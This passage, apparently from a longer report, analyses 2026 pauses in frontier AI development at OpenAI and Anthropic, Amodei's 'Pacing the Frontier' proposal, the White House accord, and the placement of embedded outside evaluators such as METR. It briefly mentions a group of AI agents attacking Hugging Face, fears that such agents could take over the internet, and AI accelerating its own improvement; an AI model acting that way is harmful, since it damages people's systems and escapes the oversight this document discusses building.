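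Anthropic's own incidents are enough to explain this pause. Its policy no longer contained a general promise to stop, so the pause did not come from an earlier commitment. Hugging Face's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. If so, a danger found at one company helped cause a pause at another, though that is different from stopping because a rival has stopped.

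| What the company halted | Trigger | How long | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training after the intrusion | Incident | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 18 August |
| OpenAI's less secure work on Astra | Capability threshold | Varied by job | 7 August |
| Anthropic's external evaluations and riskier RL environments | Incident | Several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI's training and tool use for its most capable models | Incident | 11 days | About 25 September |
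| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test of behaviour | Missed its planned October release | 28 September |

Rivals could hardly have matched pauses they didn't know about. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it was over. The public learned of the second pause in September, about five days after it began, and OpenAI waited until 23 October to announce that it had ended on 1 October. A rival that wanted to pause only while OpenAI did would have had six days to join in, and might then have stayed paused three weeks longer than OpenAI. Alaga and Schuett proposed prompt notice to other developers for this reason.

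The other companies kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times, and 9to5Mac reported the release of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 two days later, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended, according to 9to5Google.

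These dates are weak evidence about training, because a rival could have quietly slowed its next training run in August and still launched a product that month. But a company that slowed out of caution would probably have wanted credit for it, and none claimed to have stopped because OpenAI had.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

Staff at AI companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. When Amodei called for a general slowdown on 12 September, he linked to the letter and used its title as his slogan.

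In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a shared slowdown. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier developer should act as though the attack had happened to it.

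Amodei said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is at least as long as Barnes and Chan had hoped for, and he wanted to use the time in much the same way. But he did not ask anyone to halt training. He proposed three steps:

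1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check compliance.

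Only the last two steps could restrain developers, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, though that step could still help with the others. Amodei argued that companies can draw up standards together while they wait for laws, and that this will go better if evaluators can verify what each company is doing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". Barnes had seen the same need for verification in 2023.

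### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would delay customers' access but leave a company free to use its newest model to build the next one.

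Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. These executives gave up little by supporting the idea. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were raising money to build more powerful systems.

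Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He gave Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns as an example of what a company could do by itself. The delay was another halt that a developer chose for its own reasons.

President Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. In China, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The suspicion had some grounds, because Amodei wanted to combine the slowdown with tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

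Some critics wanted AI slowed but did not trust the man proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karnofsky had thought an offer to accept limits was most credible coming from the leader. But whether a slowdown sets the leader back depends on its terms, since a limit that holds every company to the same rate of progress keeps the leader in front.

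### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to set up internal controls and to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and made clear he did not want to impede the industry.

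The United States and China also agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that they would also begin a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could help a test result lead to a delay, because a government might believe a warning from the other government even if it would dismiss the same warning from a rival's company or testing agency. But the two governments did not agree on what either would do after receiving a warning.

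Companies that sign the accord agree to let others look at their work, but they don't have to delay it. So Meta could sign two weeks after its chief executive had questioned the need for a slowdown, and Trump could sponsor the accord while refusing to slow anything down. The evaluator pledges and the channel with China also let others look at the work without requiring any delay. Anthropic's only written promises to delay were still the two conditional ones in its own policy.

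In an essay published in November, Amodei called for legislation that would set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and manage the pace of development generally. The legislation would also cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

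### The evaluators move in

The promises of transparency produced results. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customers' data or confidential legal advice. They also normally can't see the design of the models, because METR works for other companies too.

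METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to redact passages in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. This is a large improvement on the confidentiality agreements that restricted METR's early work.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator raised more doubts. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should be an embedded evaluator at a company they do other significant business with. A firm that risks losing a valuable partner has a reason to judge it leniently, whatever its contract allows it to publish.

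OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators at OpenAI may learn less from its staff than their formal access suggests.

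On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz made a milder version of the same complaint about both companies. Both have trade secrets to protect and had found full access expensive and inconvenient.

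Evaluators need this access because some dangers appear long before a model is finished. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a test of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who watch training could give a warning while the model can still be delayed. Under the terms announced so far, they can publish that warning, but the company decides whether to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

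### Did naming the danger make an agreement likelier?

The best evidence that it did comes from Amodei, who said that the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened at a rival company, was one of two things that convinced him to ask for a slowdown. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. In February, Karnofsky had seen almost no political support for slowing AI down. Within eleven weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure, the two leading developers had offered outsiders much closer access and six companies had signed the accord.

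Other events also contributed to the calls for a slowdown. Amodei's first reason was the speed of AI progress, which might have convinced him even without the attack. Anthropic had had similar incidents, and one of its researchers had just resigned with a public warning. But Amodei and others could point to the intrusion as something that had already happened, and that argument would have been much weaker if OpenAI had kept the details private.

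Only the companies that had found a problem were delayed. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than 7 percent of the year that Barnes and Chan hoped for, and some training continued during the first. OpenAI also used part of that time for repairs it would have had to make eventually. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not seem to expect the rest of the industry to hold back. Axios quoted him on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

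By early December, the companies had announced no joint pause. They had asked for an antitrust exemption so they could slow down together, but the officials responsible were sceptical. Amodei was still asking for laws on the pace of AI development, which suggests the developers had not reached an agreement themselves.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would accept a pause if he could get one. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. If the answer is yes, Anthropic is building under pressure from its rivals and would stop if it could be sure that they would too. If the answer is no, even certainty that its rivals would stop would only slow Anthropic down, because Amodei also objects to losing the benefits of AI and believes that careful companies can build it safely.

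A public warning could still delay dangerous AI more than the pause that comes with it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, the events of the summer raised the chance of a one-year slowdown by all the leading developers from 2 percent to 7 percent. This would add 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days, to the expected slowdown. That is a little less than the 25 days OpenAI lost, but it would apply to every developer in the agreement, whereas OpenAI's lost days may not have delayed the first dangerous system at all. Nobody can measure such a change in probability, so supporters and sceptics of agreements can each choose numbers that fit their views.

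The evaluators may be the most useful result of these months. METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is close to being Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but for now it can't do that job. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other projects with the company, and it has no announced power to warn OpenAI privately about what it sees. OpenAI would have to wait for the published report, and neither company has promised to stop because of what METR finds at the other.
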